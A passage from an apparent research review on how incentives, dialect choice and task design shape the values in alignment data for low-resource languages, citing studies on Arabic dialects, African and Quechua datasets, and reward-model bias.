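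Madjiheurem and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the effort wording and a plain promise to reward agreement, so their experiment is not evidence that such a promise makes people conform. It also can't show whether the best wording made workers more careful or just better at guessing popular answers. Even correctness was defined by popularity, since they counted an answer as correct if it was the most common one or had at least half as many votes as the most common one.

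The winning wording was a plain-English attempt at the "peer truth serum", a payment rule designed to reward honesty. One version divides the payment for a match by the share of raters the organisers expect to give that answer. Suppose they expect 10% of raters to call the widow joke offensive, but our rater thinks the real figure is 20%. The honest answer has an expected payment of 0.2/0.1, or 2 units, compared with 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, for the popular answer. If the rater also thinks the figure is 10%, both answers have an expected payment of 1 unit, so the rater gains nothing by lying. The rule works only if raters understand it and the organisers have sensible expectations, and those conditions are hard for a new project in a small language to meet.

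Rewarding raters for being consistent with their own earlier answers would be simpler. *CRACKS* reports self-consistency for each worker, and a rater with very unusual opinions can still be perfectly consistent.

Raters may conform even without a bonus. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, draw on studies of data workers who faced unrealistic workloads and strict quality requirements, and sometimes had to work unpaid overtime to meet them. These workers tended to put what they thought the client wanted ahead of their own views. A project that hires a varied group of raters under those conditions may get data that is much less varied than the group.

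### Whether pay spoils motivation

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers rely too much on money. It cites a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children were promised a reward for drawing, some got a surprise reward and some got nothing. Those promised a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than the others, and their pictures were rated slightly worse.

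Santy and colleagues offer two explanations. People who receive a reward may conclude they are doing the activity for the reward, or they may feel controlled and stop seeing the activity as their own choice. On data platforms, they argue, this leads to a vicious cycle in which workers lose interest, organisers raise pay and tighten control, and workers respond with shortcuts such as having a chatbot do the task. The researchers contrast this with Wikipedia, where people do good work for free, and recommend using pay sparingly.

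I expect this argument to apply to some tasks far more than others, and the psychology research that Laux and colleagues review is consistent with that. Several meta-analyses agree that pay improves performance on boring work but disagree about its effect on interesting work. Most people find labelling two thousand tweets boring, so they have little enthusiasm for pay to undermine. They are more likely to enjoy writing questions about their grandmother's cooking. The risk is therefore greatest for written prompts, where contributors' own interests determine what the model learns to talk about.

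The drawing experiment also measured what children did after the rewards stopped, so its findings are a warning for projects that pay contributors during a pilot and then rely on them to continue unpaid. The findings are less of a concern for projects that pay throughout.

More importantly, Santy and colleagues are mainly concerned with the quality of what contributors produce, but whose values enter the data also depends on who can take part. An unpaid project can collect sincere, carefully written data that comes only from people with spare time. Pay doesn't guarantee a broad group, as the highly educated contributors to AfriVoices-KE show, but many people cannot take part without it.

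Another reason to pay contributors, apart from data quality, is that others will profit from their work. A fair hourly wage that doesn't depend on which answers people give seems the best compromise, because it compensates them for their time without giving them a reason to rush or hide their opinions.

### Credit and authorship

*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who worked on over 70 low-resource languages. More than 67% said that at least one project had not given them proper credit, such as pay for a long labelling task or authorship of a paper about data they had helped build. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Others had been told that helping speakers of their language should be reward enough.

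We cannot tell from the 67% figure how common this is among contributors generally. Ousidhoum and colleagues found respondents through social media and professional networks, and they acknowledge a risk of selection bias. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But the survey targeted people in the research community, who are probably better placed to demand credit than a villager who labels data for a week.

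Authorship is easy for a project to offer and valuable to a student who needs publications, but worth little to a farmer, so offering it skews the pool of contributors further towards the highly educated. It can also reward volume. *With Registered Reports Towards Large Scale Data Curation* (2020) proposes making people authors once they label a minimum amount of data. It also suggests publishing a ranking and ordering authors by how much they labelled, to discourage people from stopping at the minimum. Like Aya's leaderboard, this could encourage a few people to do most of the work.

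Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying labellers properly, with legally binding contracts as one way to guarantee it. They also recommend a different route to authorship, in which labellers could qualify by choosing culturally relevant examples, explaining difficult cases, analysing a model's errors or helping to write the paper. Unlike a place in a ranking, this would give contributors some influence over how other researchers interpret their judgements.

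### Scarce experts and community ownership

In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) uses "annotation scarcity paradox" to mean that developers can build and scale language models much faster than communities can supply people qualified to judge them. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) Checking whether a chatbot's answer is fluent, safe and culturally appropriate takes deep knowledge of the language, and for many languages very few available people have it. Although their skills are scarce, these people often work for little or no pay and have little say over the resulting models.

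Marivate's survey is selective, draws mostly on African examples and mainly covers evaluation, but the same few people are likely to be in demand for training data too. If every project in a language relies on the same five experts, those five may write the training examples, rank the responses and judge the finished model, and their blind spots would go unnoticed at every stage.

Marivate proposes community ownership as one remedy. Singh and colleagues released Aya under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use the data, including companies that contributed nothing. Marivate lists alternatives such as Kaitiakitanga (a Māori word for guardianship), the Esethu Framework and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). They share the principle that communities keep ownership of their linguistic heritage and decide how others use it.

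A community that controls its data can decide who may use it, for what purpose and in return for what. It could let local universities train on the data for free, charge foreign companies and refuse a firm that sells surveillance software. Marivate suggests that revenue from commercial users could help pay for data work after a research grant runs out.

Somebody has to make these decisions on the community's behalf, and it's not obvious who. Swahili speakers live in several countries and have no common government. A university department, a broadcaster and a council of elders might all claim to represent a language, and they might disagree about whether a chatbot should learn from religious texts. Leaving these decisions to the contributors is no easier, because if votes depended on the amount of work done, one person would control all of Aya's Zulu data.

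The people best placed to run a licensing body may already have the most influence, and holding the licence would give their preferences legal force. Marivate warns that global volunteer projects can over-represent emigrants and people with good internet access. Some of Ousidhoum and colleagues' respondents complained that well-funded institutions and established researchers favour the standardised form of a language.

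Control over how data is used does not in itself change the values in it. A model would learn the same things from a thousand Wolof examples under NOODL as under Apache 2.0. But the promise of control could change who contributes, especially where people distrust outsiders, as many did in Kenya. It might also make contributors willing to write about subjects they would otherwise keep private. However, if a community refuses permission, a developer may fall back on translated English data, which reflects the judgements of English speakers.

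Control over a project's design affects values much more directly, because the people who choose the questions and define "hateful" shape every judgement that follows. Peter and Devlin find that even well-intentioned alignment projects usually stop at consultation, where people give their opinions but have no power over the final model. In one case, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's list had little overlap with its own, but adopted only one of the principles people had voted for.

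### From incentives to a model's values

There is very little direct evidence that any of these incentives changes the values a model learns. The pay and framing experiments measured how well people labelled entrances, rangeland, puzzles and emotions, but none then trained a language model and compared its values. Aya's length finding is the closest evidence because it comes from real alignment data, but it has no comparison group and concerns style rather than morals or norms.

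A project could test how pay affects the data by recruiting three groups of speakers to answer the same prompts. It would recruit the first two groups as volunteers, then tell the second group just before they start that they will receive an hourly wage. It would advertise the same wage to the third group when recruiting them. Differences between the first and second groups would show how pay changes what people produce, because both signed up to work for free. Differences between the second and third would mostly show how pay changes who signs up, because both work for the same wage. The project could then train a copy of the same model on each group's data and compare the models' answers. It could also pay the first group after they finish, when the money can no longer affect their work.

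## Choosing which dialect the data is written in

After recruiting contributors, a project has to decide which form of the language they will write. Many projects never discuss this, and the data then tends to be in the standard variety, the form that schools, newspapers and officials use. Some of the researchers Ousidhoum and colleagues surveyed had complained about this.

Arabic shows how much the choice can matter. Children grow up speaking Moroccan, Egyptian or another dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic at school. In *AL-QASIDA*, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) note that Modern Standard Arabic has no native speakers, and cite an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. They also give Standard, Egyptian and Jordanian versions of the sentence "I want to tell you something very good", which have no words in common.

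### How one variety takes over

Datasets usually label each language with a short code, and one code can cover dialects whose speakers barely understand one another. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited three public speech datasets. They asked native speakers of about 40 languages to check random samples and ran classifiers on some of the text. In one dataset, FLEURS, the "Egyptian Arabic" set is 98.6% Standard Arabic and has no sentences purely in dialect. The "Cantonese" set is about 90% Standard Written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin, and the classifier found no Cantonese in the rest. The Fula set covers only a Senegalese dialect, although more people speak the Guinean one.

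Lau and colleagues suspect that the labelling format partly caused the mislabelling of the Egyptian set. The format pairs a language with a country, and Standard Arabic doesn't belong to any one country, so the creators may have picked Egypt as the nearest fit. Mislabelling like this is hard to notice from test results, because a developer who trains and tests a system on the same "Cantonese" data will see good scores even though the system produces the wrong variety.

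The text that is easiest to find also tends to be in the standard dialect. FLEURS took its sentences from Wikipedia, and Singh and colleagues observe that news is the easiest text to find online in many African languages, which skews datasets towards the grammar and vocabulary of news reports. Developers sometimes leave out dialect data they already have. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) aims to make models behave in culturally appropriate ways, but uses only the Standard Arabic portion of one of its training datasets.

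Spelling rules have a similar effect because often only the standard variety has them. Aya's first criterion was that a good pair contain no grammatical or spelling mistakes. Someone who writes Malay the way people talk in their home region has no dictionary to prove the spelling right, and a reviewer from the capital may well "correct" it. Singh and colleagues don't measure how often this happened. But Aya released contributors' original pairs as well as the edited versions, so researchers could check whether editing moved the language towards the standard.

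Finally, the contributors may mostly come from one region. Aya asked its registered users which dialects they knew, and only 6.6%, about 200 people, named any. Answering was optional, so the other 93.4% didn't necessarily speak a standard variety. The Malay data is clearer evidence, since Singh and colleagues report that it has no contributions in regional dialects widely spoken in parts of Malaysia.

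AfriVoices-KE, the Kenyan speech project, kept much better records. The last column of this table gives the effective number of dialects, calculated with the formula for the effective number of contributors.

| Language | Share of the data | Effective number of dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | Maxatiri 100% | 1.0 |
| Maasai | Maasai 97.0%, Samburu 3.0% | 1.1 |
| Kalenjin | Kipsigis 56.7%, Nandi 43.3% | 2.0 |
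| Dholuo | Nyanduat 50.7%, Milambo 49.3% | 2.0 |
| Kikuyu | Gĩ-Kabete 36.7%, Ki-Murang'a 31.6%, Ki-Mathira 23.5%, Kirinyaga 8.2% | 3.4 |

Wanzare and colleagues deliberately gave priority to dialects common in formal media so that more people would understand the recordings, and for Somali they chose the dialect that serves as the written standard. They limited Kalenjin to its two largest dialect groups, so the fairly even split in the table leaves out the 30–40% of Kalenjin speakers who belong to neither. They describe quotas for gender and age but none for dialect. They also don't report how many people speak Samburu, which we would need to know to judge whether 3% is too little.

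### Puno Quechua and the cost of separating dialects

A project can avoid all this by giving each dialect its own dataset, but each dataset may then be tiny. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) describes adding Puno Quechua, from southern Peru, to Mozilla's volunteer speech project. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 43 varieties of Quechua, while the Peruvian government recognises four regional groupings. Common Voice follows Ethnologue's finer division and has 17 varieties so far, with 191.1 hours of recordings from 238 speakers, an average of 14 speakers per variety. Of the roughly 474,000 speakers of Puno Quechua, 14 have contributed a total of 12 hours. Chimborazo Highland Quichua has no recordings yet.

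Before anyone can record in a new variety, volunteers have to translate at least 20% of the website's interface into it and collect copyright-free sentences. The Puno team collected 2,065 sentences and found that expensive internet access and limited digital skills kept people from taking part.

Huaman and colleagues still favour separate datasets because vocabulary differs even among neighbouring varieties. For example, "a lot" is *ashkha* in Puno Quechua but a different word in other southern varieties. But keeping the varieties separate also put pressure on the team to tidy up the language. Bilingual speakers often mix Quechua with Spanish, and the team tried to minimise this by choosing topics such as farming and daily life. The 40 questions they uploaded for spontaneous speech were all about agriculture and food. In alignment data, a choice like that would teach a model that people use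 Quechua to discuss farming and food but not subjects such as banking.

### Poor dialect and the wrong norms

Dialect imbalance can do harm if a model understands or writes the underrepresented dialects badly, or if it learns the norms of the people who speak the dominant one, such as how many times to refuse an offer of food.

A model can write a dialect well without reflecting its speakers' values, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a woman in Casablanca asks, in Moroccan Arabic, how to turn down a wedding invitation. One model replies in stiff Standard Arabic with advice that is sensible by Moroccan standards. Another replies in perfect Moroccan Arabic with advice better suited to Riyadh. Only the second model would pass a test of dialect ability.

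Poor performance in a dialect doesn't show that a model has absorbed the values of people who don't speak it. The two problems probably tend to occur together, because a project that leaves out dialect speakers loses both their words and their opinions. But contributors from every region might have written in the standard variety because the instructions told them to, in which case the data would lack their dialects but could still include their opinions. To show whose values a model has absorbed, a study would have to compare the model's answers with the views of people who speak each variety.

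When a model refuses text in dialect, it can be hard to tell whether the refusal reflects moral disapproval or a gap in the training data. *Mizan* (2026), a test of models on Iraqi Arabic, found that safety training led models to block everyday dialect words such as *khosh*, which means "good". *Mizan* attributes this to safety data that contains too little dialect, so that a common word looks like an anomaly.

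*The Alignment Veto* (2025) provides some evidence about norms by putting the same questions to models for 14 Arabic-speaking countries. When the questions were in Arabic, all 14 countries received identical answers 66.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% in English. Writing in Arabic therefore seems to make models less sensitive to differences between Arab countries, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that local-language data will bring local norms. But the study varied only the country, not the dialect, so it doesn't show whether a question in Moroccan Arabic would get a more Moroccan answer.

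### Do reward models mark dialects down?

If a reward model gives dialect lower scores, training will push a chatbot towards the standard variety whether or not any rater wanted that. The most detailed test is in English, the language with the most resources. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models treated White Mainstream English and African American Language, a variety that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and used rule-based software to rewrite all the text in African American Language. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

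All 17 models picked the preferred response less often in African American Language than in mainstream English. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, with a maximum of 7, and was statistically significant for 12 models. On the PIN question, one model favoured a refusal in mainstream English but the answer "1234" in African American Language.

This is evidence of the first harm only. The drop shows that reward models apply the original preferences less reliably to dialect. Mire and colleagues assumed that those preferences would still hold after the rewriting and did not ask speakers of African American Language which responses they liked, so the test could not have detected whether the speakers' preferences were different.

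Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for two versions of the same response. All 17 models favoured mainstream English on the software's rewrites, with moderate to large effect sizes (0.44 to 1.03). But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference.

It's not clear which of these results to trust. The human texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. But the rewrites may read oddly. Students who spoke the variety rated earlier output from some of the same software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so some of the penalty may be for clumsy writing. The same doubt applies to the study's finding that all 17 models preferred a mainstream reply even when the prompt was in African American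 Language.

Later work also suggests that the penalty is not uniform. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that eight reward models scored mainstream and African American English significantly differently, while two others did not. The direction of the difference varied by topic, and every model favoured the mainstream version on some tasks and the dialect on others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models and found that all of them assigned a higher probability to a mainstream continuation, even after a passage in dialect. When the models had to choose between two continuations, however, Gemma-3 picked the dialect one 63.4% of the time.

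The evidence from English indicates that dialect affects reward models' scores in ways that have little to do with content, and that it doesn't always lower them. A similar test for Samburu or Puno Quechua would first need preference pairs in those varieties.

### Does post-training make models avoid Arabic dialects?

Robinson and colleagues tested nine language models on the dialects of eight countries, from Kuwait to Morocco. Arabic is a mixed case for resources: Singh and colleagues class Standard Arabic as high-resource, but the dialects have far less labelled data. Each response received a score:

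score = P(the response is in dialect) × P(the response is from the right country)

Separate classifiers estimated the two probabilities, which are multiplied to give the score. A response that is 90% likely to be dialectal and 60% likely to be Egyptian therefore scores 0.54 as Egyptian Arabic. Even a faultless answer in Standard Arabic scores about zero, because it is not dialectal.

When the prompts were in dialect, nearly every score was below 0.5. When a prompt in English asked for a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half the dialects. The models understood dialect fairly well, and human judges found no loss of fluency when the models wrote it, but most of the time the models answered in Standard Arabic. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic.

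To find out whether post-training was responsible, Robinson and colleagues compared three of the models with their pretrained versions. Command-R and Command-R+ kept to the user's dialect better before post-training than after it. Both versions of Llama 3.1 were among the best in the study. Post-training can evidently push a model away from dialect, but it doesn't have to. Skipping post-training isn't a solution, because the pretrained Command-R+ was poor at following instructions, and its apparent skill at dialect came partly from repeating the prompt.

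Robinson and colleagues think the cause is that post-training data is mostly in formal Standard Arabic. This is plausible, but they did not retrain a model on different data to test it. They found that putting five example exchanges in the prompt raised all of Command-R+'s dialect scores, so the model had evidently retained some dialect ability that it did not show without the examples.

Those models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. *Mizan* reports a dialect gap of 14–18 points in every current system it tested, including one released three days earlier. Two models built for Arabic did worse on the dialect than a general-purpose model of the same size. Fine-tuning on dialect may involve a trade-off. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that this fine-tuning helped with some dialects, especially Moroccan, but made models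 worse at replying in Standard Arabic.

### Do raters agree less about dialect?

Dialect can affect the labels as well as the text. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) examined 15 sets of labels for Arabic texts that organisers had assigned to raters at random, regardless of the raters' dialects. Software scored each text from 0 (Standard Arabic) to 1 (strongly dialectal). They sorted the texts into ten bands by score and calculated how often all of a text's raters agreed in each band.

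In twelve of the sets, raters judged whether a text was, for example, sarcastic, positive or hateful. In eight of those twelve, full agreement became significantly less common as dialectness rose. In the other three sets, raters named the dialect, and they agreed more on strongly dialectal texts, presumably because these contained more clues.

Raters of the eight sets may have struggled with dialects they didn't speak, but Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the raters spoke. People also tend to use dialect for personal messages, which may be harder for anybody to classify. Two earlier studies that Keleg and colleagues summarise did compare how raters judged their own dialect and others. Raters were more accurate about sarcasm and more lenient about hate speech in their own dialect.

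Of all this research, the finding on leniency comes closest to showing a change in values. If a project sends Moroccan posts to Egyptian raters, the raters may label more posts hateful than Moroccans would, and a chatbot trained on those labels could learn to treat ordinary Moroccan speech as unacceptable. High agreement between raters doesn't rule this out. Three raters all labelled one strongly dialectal comment as hate speech, but Keleg and colleagues point out that someone could have judged it by the phrase "you insect" without understanding the rest.

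### The case for a standard and the case for dialects

Writing the data in a standard variety lets one dataset serve the most people. Most Arabic speakers can largely understand Standard Arabic, but many Iraqis would struggle to follow a dataset in Moroccan Arabic. People also need the standard for exams, job applications and letters to the council, and a chatbot could help them practise it. Some speakers may prefer it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their variety as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

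For languages that have no settled written form, Lau and colleagues also argue that projects should agree on a spelling and script with speakers and linguists, then prescribe it to contributors. Common Voice's Taiwanese Southern Min data had no agreed script. Speakers disagree about whether to write in Chinese characters, Latin letters or a mixture, so contributors put each prompt in both scripts to let everybody take part. People then read each prompt aloud only once, so the recordings did not match the text.

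The most practical consideration is the supply of contributors. If a project divides twenty contributors among five dialects, each dialect's data reflects the outlook of four people. Even Arabic projects can struggle to find the right speakers. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), native speakers of Syrian Arabic produced the Saudi questions and native speakers of Palestinian Arabic produced the Emirati ones. According to the paper, anyone working outside their native dialect had lived in the relevant country for at least 13 years.

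However, requiring a standard variety excludes some speakers. Robinson and colleagues point out that many Arabic speakers with little schooling are not proficient in Standard Arabic. A project that accepts only the standard loses them as contributors, which adds to the effect of other filters that favour graduates. Some judgements also depend on wording that the standard lacks. Cousins might tease each other with an insult that has no formal equivalent, and a rater who sees only a formal paraphrase can't say whether the original was rude.

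Dialect data improves a model's norms only if dialect speakers supply the content. A project that translated 5,000 Standard Arabic answers into five dialects would have 25,000 examples of the same people's opinions.

The best compromise is probably to divide the work by subject. Examples about arithmetic and passport renewals can be written in the standard language, since their wording matters little. Dialect speakers could then spend their limited time on greetings, jokes, insults and family advice, where wording and norms are hardest to separate.

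### Tags, matched raters, minimum shares and separate results

Dialect tags are the cheapest improvement. Aya tagged contributors who chose to name a dialect, but a person who speaks Samburu at home may write in Maasai, so a project should also tag each text and allow several tags per text. *NADI 2024* (2024), a competition in identifying Arabic dialects, asked native speakers whether each sentence was valid in their own country, so one sentence could belong to several countries. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 66% of the supposed errors made by a program that had to pick a single dialect were not errors.

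Matching raters to dialects takes more organisation. To save effort, Keleg and colleagues suggest doing it only for strongly dialectal texts, which need a native speaker of the dialect. The dialect of these texts should also be easier to identify with software. Any Arabic speaker could judge texts close to Standard Arabic, which made up more than half the texts in six of their 15 sets.

Raters from the right place can still assume that everyone there speaks as they do. *DialectLLM* (2026), which covers varieties of English, told raters to judge general usage in their country, not their personal usage. In 82.1% of cases across five dialects, all three raters for the dialect agreed on whether a feature was present. That project could hire professional linguists, which few projects in small languages can do.

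A minimum share for each dialect needn't be expensive if a project plans for it. AfriVoices-KE has 505 hours of Maasai, of which about 15 are Samburu. Raising Samburu to 15% of the total would take about 71 more hours. At the project's rate of $16 per validated hour, paying the speakers would cost around $1,100, not including recruitment and transcription. The project should also set a minimum number of speakers for each dialect, or one person could fill the whole Samburu quota.

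Filling a quota with machine-written text is riskier. *AraDetox* (2026) used language models to rewrite offensive Arabic posts in several dialects. GPT's "Gulf" and "Levantine" versions resembled a reference collection of Egyptian Arabic more than they resembled collections in their own dialects. The paper attributes this partly to vocabulary that informal varieties share, but a project that relied on such text might fill its Gulf quota with something close to Egyptian.

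Developers should also report results separately for each dialect. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right in Maasai and 50% in Samburu. If the test has the same 97:3 split as the recordings, the overall score is 88.8%, which looks fine. The test also needs a minimum share of questions in each dialect, because 3% of a 1,000-question test is only 30 Samburu questions, which gives the Samburu score a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

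## Writing the prompts, answer options and instructions

Even a varied group of contributors, each working in their own dialect, can express only the values the task allows. Suppose a rater in Lusaka sees a message from someone whose father has just died, along with two replies. One recommends counselling and the other spending time with friends. She thinks a decent reply would mention prayer, but she has no way to say so. If she clicks the second reply, the dataset will record that she prefers friends to counselling, and a model trained on it will learn nothing about prayer from her choice.

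What a contributor can express depends on who writes the prompts, who or what writes the responses, what the instructions ask for and which language they are in.

### Who writes the prompts

For *IndoPref*, Indonesian speakers wrote many of the 522 prompts from scratch. They adapted the mathematics and coding tasks from educational resources and websites, and based the summarisation tasks on existing articles and essays. Several of the ten categories, such as logic and translation, give writers little opportunity to express values, so speakers can write prompts in perfect Indonesian that contain little specific to Indonesia.

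Developers can also have a model write the prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this for part of Community Alignment, a preference dataset that Meta collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,146 prompts in English, and professional translators translated them into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. The researchers told the model to avoid subjects including politics, hate speech, physical health and human rights, presumably for safety. People's values differ widely on those subjects.

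Raters wrote the other prompts, including every prompt after the first in each conversation. The instructions encouraged them to discuss something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. These prompts cover subjects the organisers might never have thought of, but usually only one person judges the responses. The shared prompts let researchers compare raters, and 2,582 of these prompts have judgements from at least ten people. A project with five speakers could get some of both benefits if each speaker wrote forty prompts and all five judged the responses to a sample of them.

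### Why the responses are so alike

Models write the responses in most preference datasets. To test whether those responses cover the range of human values, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, 3,000 from each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four responses to each. One response was Llama's ordinary answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

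For 70% of the prompts, the opposing values came from one of two contrasts that political scientists had found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One is between traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, and secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual autonomy. The other is between survival values, which put economic and physical security first, and self-expression values, which favour tolerance, diversity and a say in decisions. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant contrast and averaged each person's scores.

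People's scores varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to score the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression region, which contained only 41% of the human scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

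I would not put much weight on the 41% figure. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these cases because Llama's answer usually duplicated one of the two opposing values, which skewed the options. But this leaves the average American with only five or six choices across the two contrasts. Even people who clicked at random would get quite varied scores from so few choices, so some of the variety is probably noise. Each model's score is an average over all the prompts, which makes the models look more uniform.

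Stronger evidence comes from a simpler test, in which models wrote four separate responses to a prompt. Averaged across the models, at least one of the four expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and survival values 30% of the time. A rater who wanted a traditional answer would usually have had none to choose. Raising the models' randomness setting did not reliably help, because it can change the wording of the responses without changing the values they express.

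### Negatively correlated sampling

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to appear in it.

Take the message from the bereaved person again, and suppose that a model mentions religion in 10% of its replies. If it writes four replies separately, the chance that none of them mentions religion is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Negatively correlated sampling works differently:

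1. The developer asks the model for four replies at once and tells it that they should represent diverse values, without naming any.
2. The model writes a first reply, which recommends counselling.
3. It writes the second reply with the first one in view. Another secular reply would add little diversity, so the chance of a religious one rises to, say, 30%.
4. If the second reply is secular too, the chance rises to 50% for the third, and then to 70% for the fourth.
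5. Software separates the replies, and the rater picks one.

The chance that no reply mentions religion is now 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 9%.

Those percentages are invented. In the real results, average coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. One of the test prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four separate replies all began "Of course!" When it wrote four replies together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

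Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more varied responses make values easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations about values, and had GPT-4o play a rater who always picks, for example, the most traditional response. They then trained Llama models on these choices and compared each with its original version, so 50% would mean no change. After DPO, the smaller Llama gave the more traditional answer 49% of the time when the responses in its training data came from one model answering separately, 56% when they came from 21 different models, and 81% when they came from one model using negatively correlated sampling. This last method did best in 31 of 32 combinations of value, model and training technique.

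Asking one model for variety worked better than asking 21 models separately. However, GPT-4o sticks to a single criterion far more than a human rater does, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the benefit only for these two contrasts.

A further problem for low-resource languages is that the model supplies the variety in the answer options, so raters still choose only among values that it can put into words. Llama might offer the rater in Lusaka a generic religious reply that no Zambian would send to a mourner. A project could add a "none of these" button and let raters write or record their own reply, which would become the preferred response in a new pair. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues similarly invited participants to describe a better response if none of the options suited them.

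### Instructions in English

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the rater picked a favourite from four responses. At the start of a conversation, three of these came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling.

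All the raters received instructions in English. The data company that hired them screened for some proficiency in English, and the raters had to explain many of their choices in English so that auditors could check them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may not represent places where people don't speak English, and that the English requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education. In India, about 82% of the raters had completed post-secondary education. The researchers built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total, but could not balance them by education.

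English may also influence the raters who pass the screening. A Hindi speaker who has to justify a choice in English might prefer giving a reason that is easy to translate, such as "this one is clearer", to explaining which Hindi word for "you" suits an older person. The dataset can't show whether this happened, because every rater worked under the same rule. A project could avoid the risk by translating the instructions, accepting explanations in the raters' own language and paying a bilingual auditor to read them.

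Translating a model judge's instructions into the raters' language can make it agree with them less often. *IndoPref* tested how often models picked the response that Indonesian raters had preferred. GPT-4.1 did so 69.8% of the time with English instructions and 63.5% with Indonesian ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate barely changed.

### Whose judgement a preference pair records

*IndoPref* comes closest to recording speakers' own judgements. Five models answered each prompt, and two groups of native speakers scored every response for relevance and fluency before choosing an overall favourite. The researchers then converted the results into 4,099 pairs. They acknowledge that the raters were few and demographically similar. The scores mainly concern quality, so a rater who found a response fluent but disrespectful could record that objection only by choosing a different favourite.

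ArabPref, the dataset described in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, records claims about 22 countries. The researchers gathered descriptions of local behaviour from English-language travel blogs, embassy advice and the existing CultureBank collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned these into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviours. A team of 40 annotators, two or three per country, checked whether the pairs were accurate for that country and rejected 15.25% of the English candidates. The paper describes this checking most clearly for the test pairs, so the 31,060 training pairs may have been checked less.

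Annotators can remove a false claim about Oman, but they have less influence over which subjects come up. Embassies and travel bloggers write for visitors, so they are likely to cover alcohol and dress codes more thoroughly than the division of an inheritance among brothers. ArabPref also tends to give each country a single norm. Its preferred responses on alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia to relatively liberal norms in Lebanon, and they hardly account for a Lebanese family that never drinks.

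In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) used no human preferences to train language tutors for ten African languages. They started from about 195,000 dictionary entries that native speakers had checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the preferred answers, and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the rejected ones. Native speakers checked 100 random samples per language but did not rank the pairs.

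In these pairs, the preferred answer is the one from the stronger model. This is sensible for teaching Zulu vocabulary, since a small model will make more mistakes. But Belay and colleagues also intended the pairs to teach style and tone, where this choice is harder to defend. If a small model addressed a Somali learner more politely than Gemini did, training would still push the tutor towards Gemini's manner.

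| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | What determined the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoPref | Indonesian speakers, partly from existing material | Five models | Native speakers' scores and favourites |
| Community Alignment | Llama and the raters | Llama | Each rater's own opinion |
| ArabPref | Gemini, from English-language sources | Gemini, from the same sources | The sources' account of local norms, with some checking by native speakers |
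| AfriLangTutor | Templates and dictionary entries | Gemini, small Llama and Gemma models | Which model wrote it |

### Labelling harms as global or local

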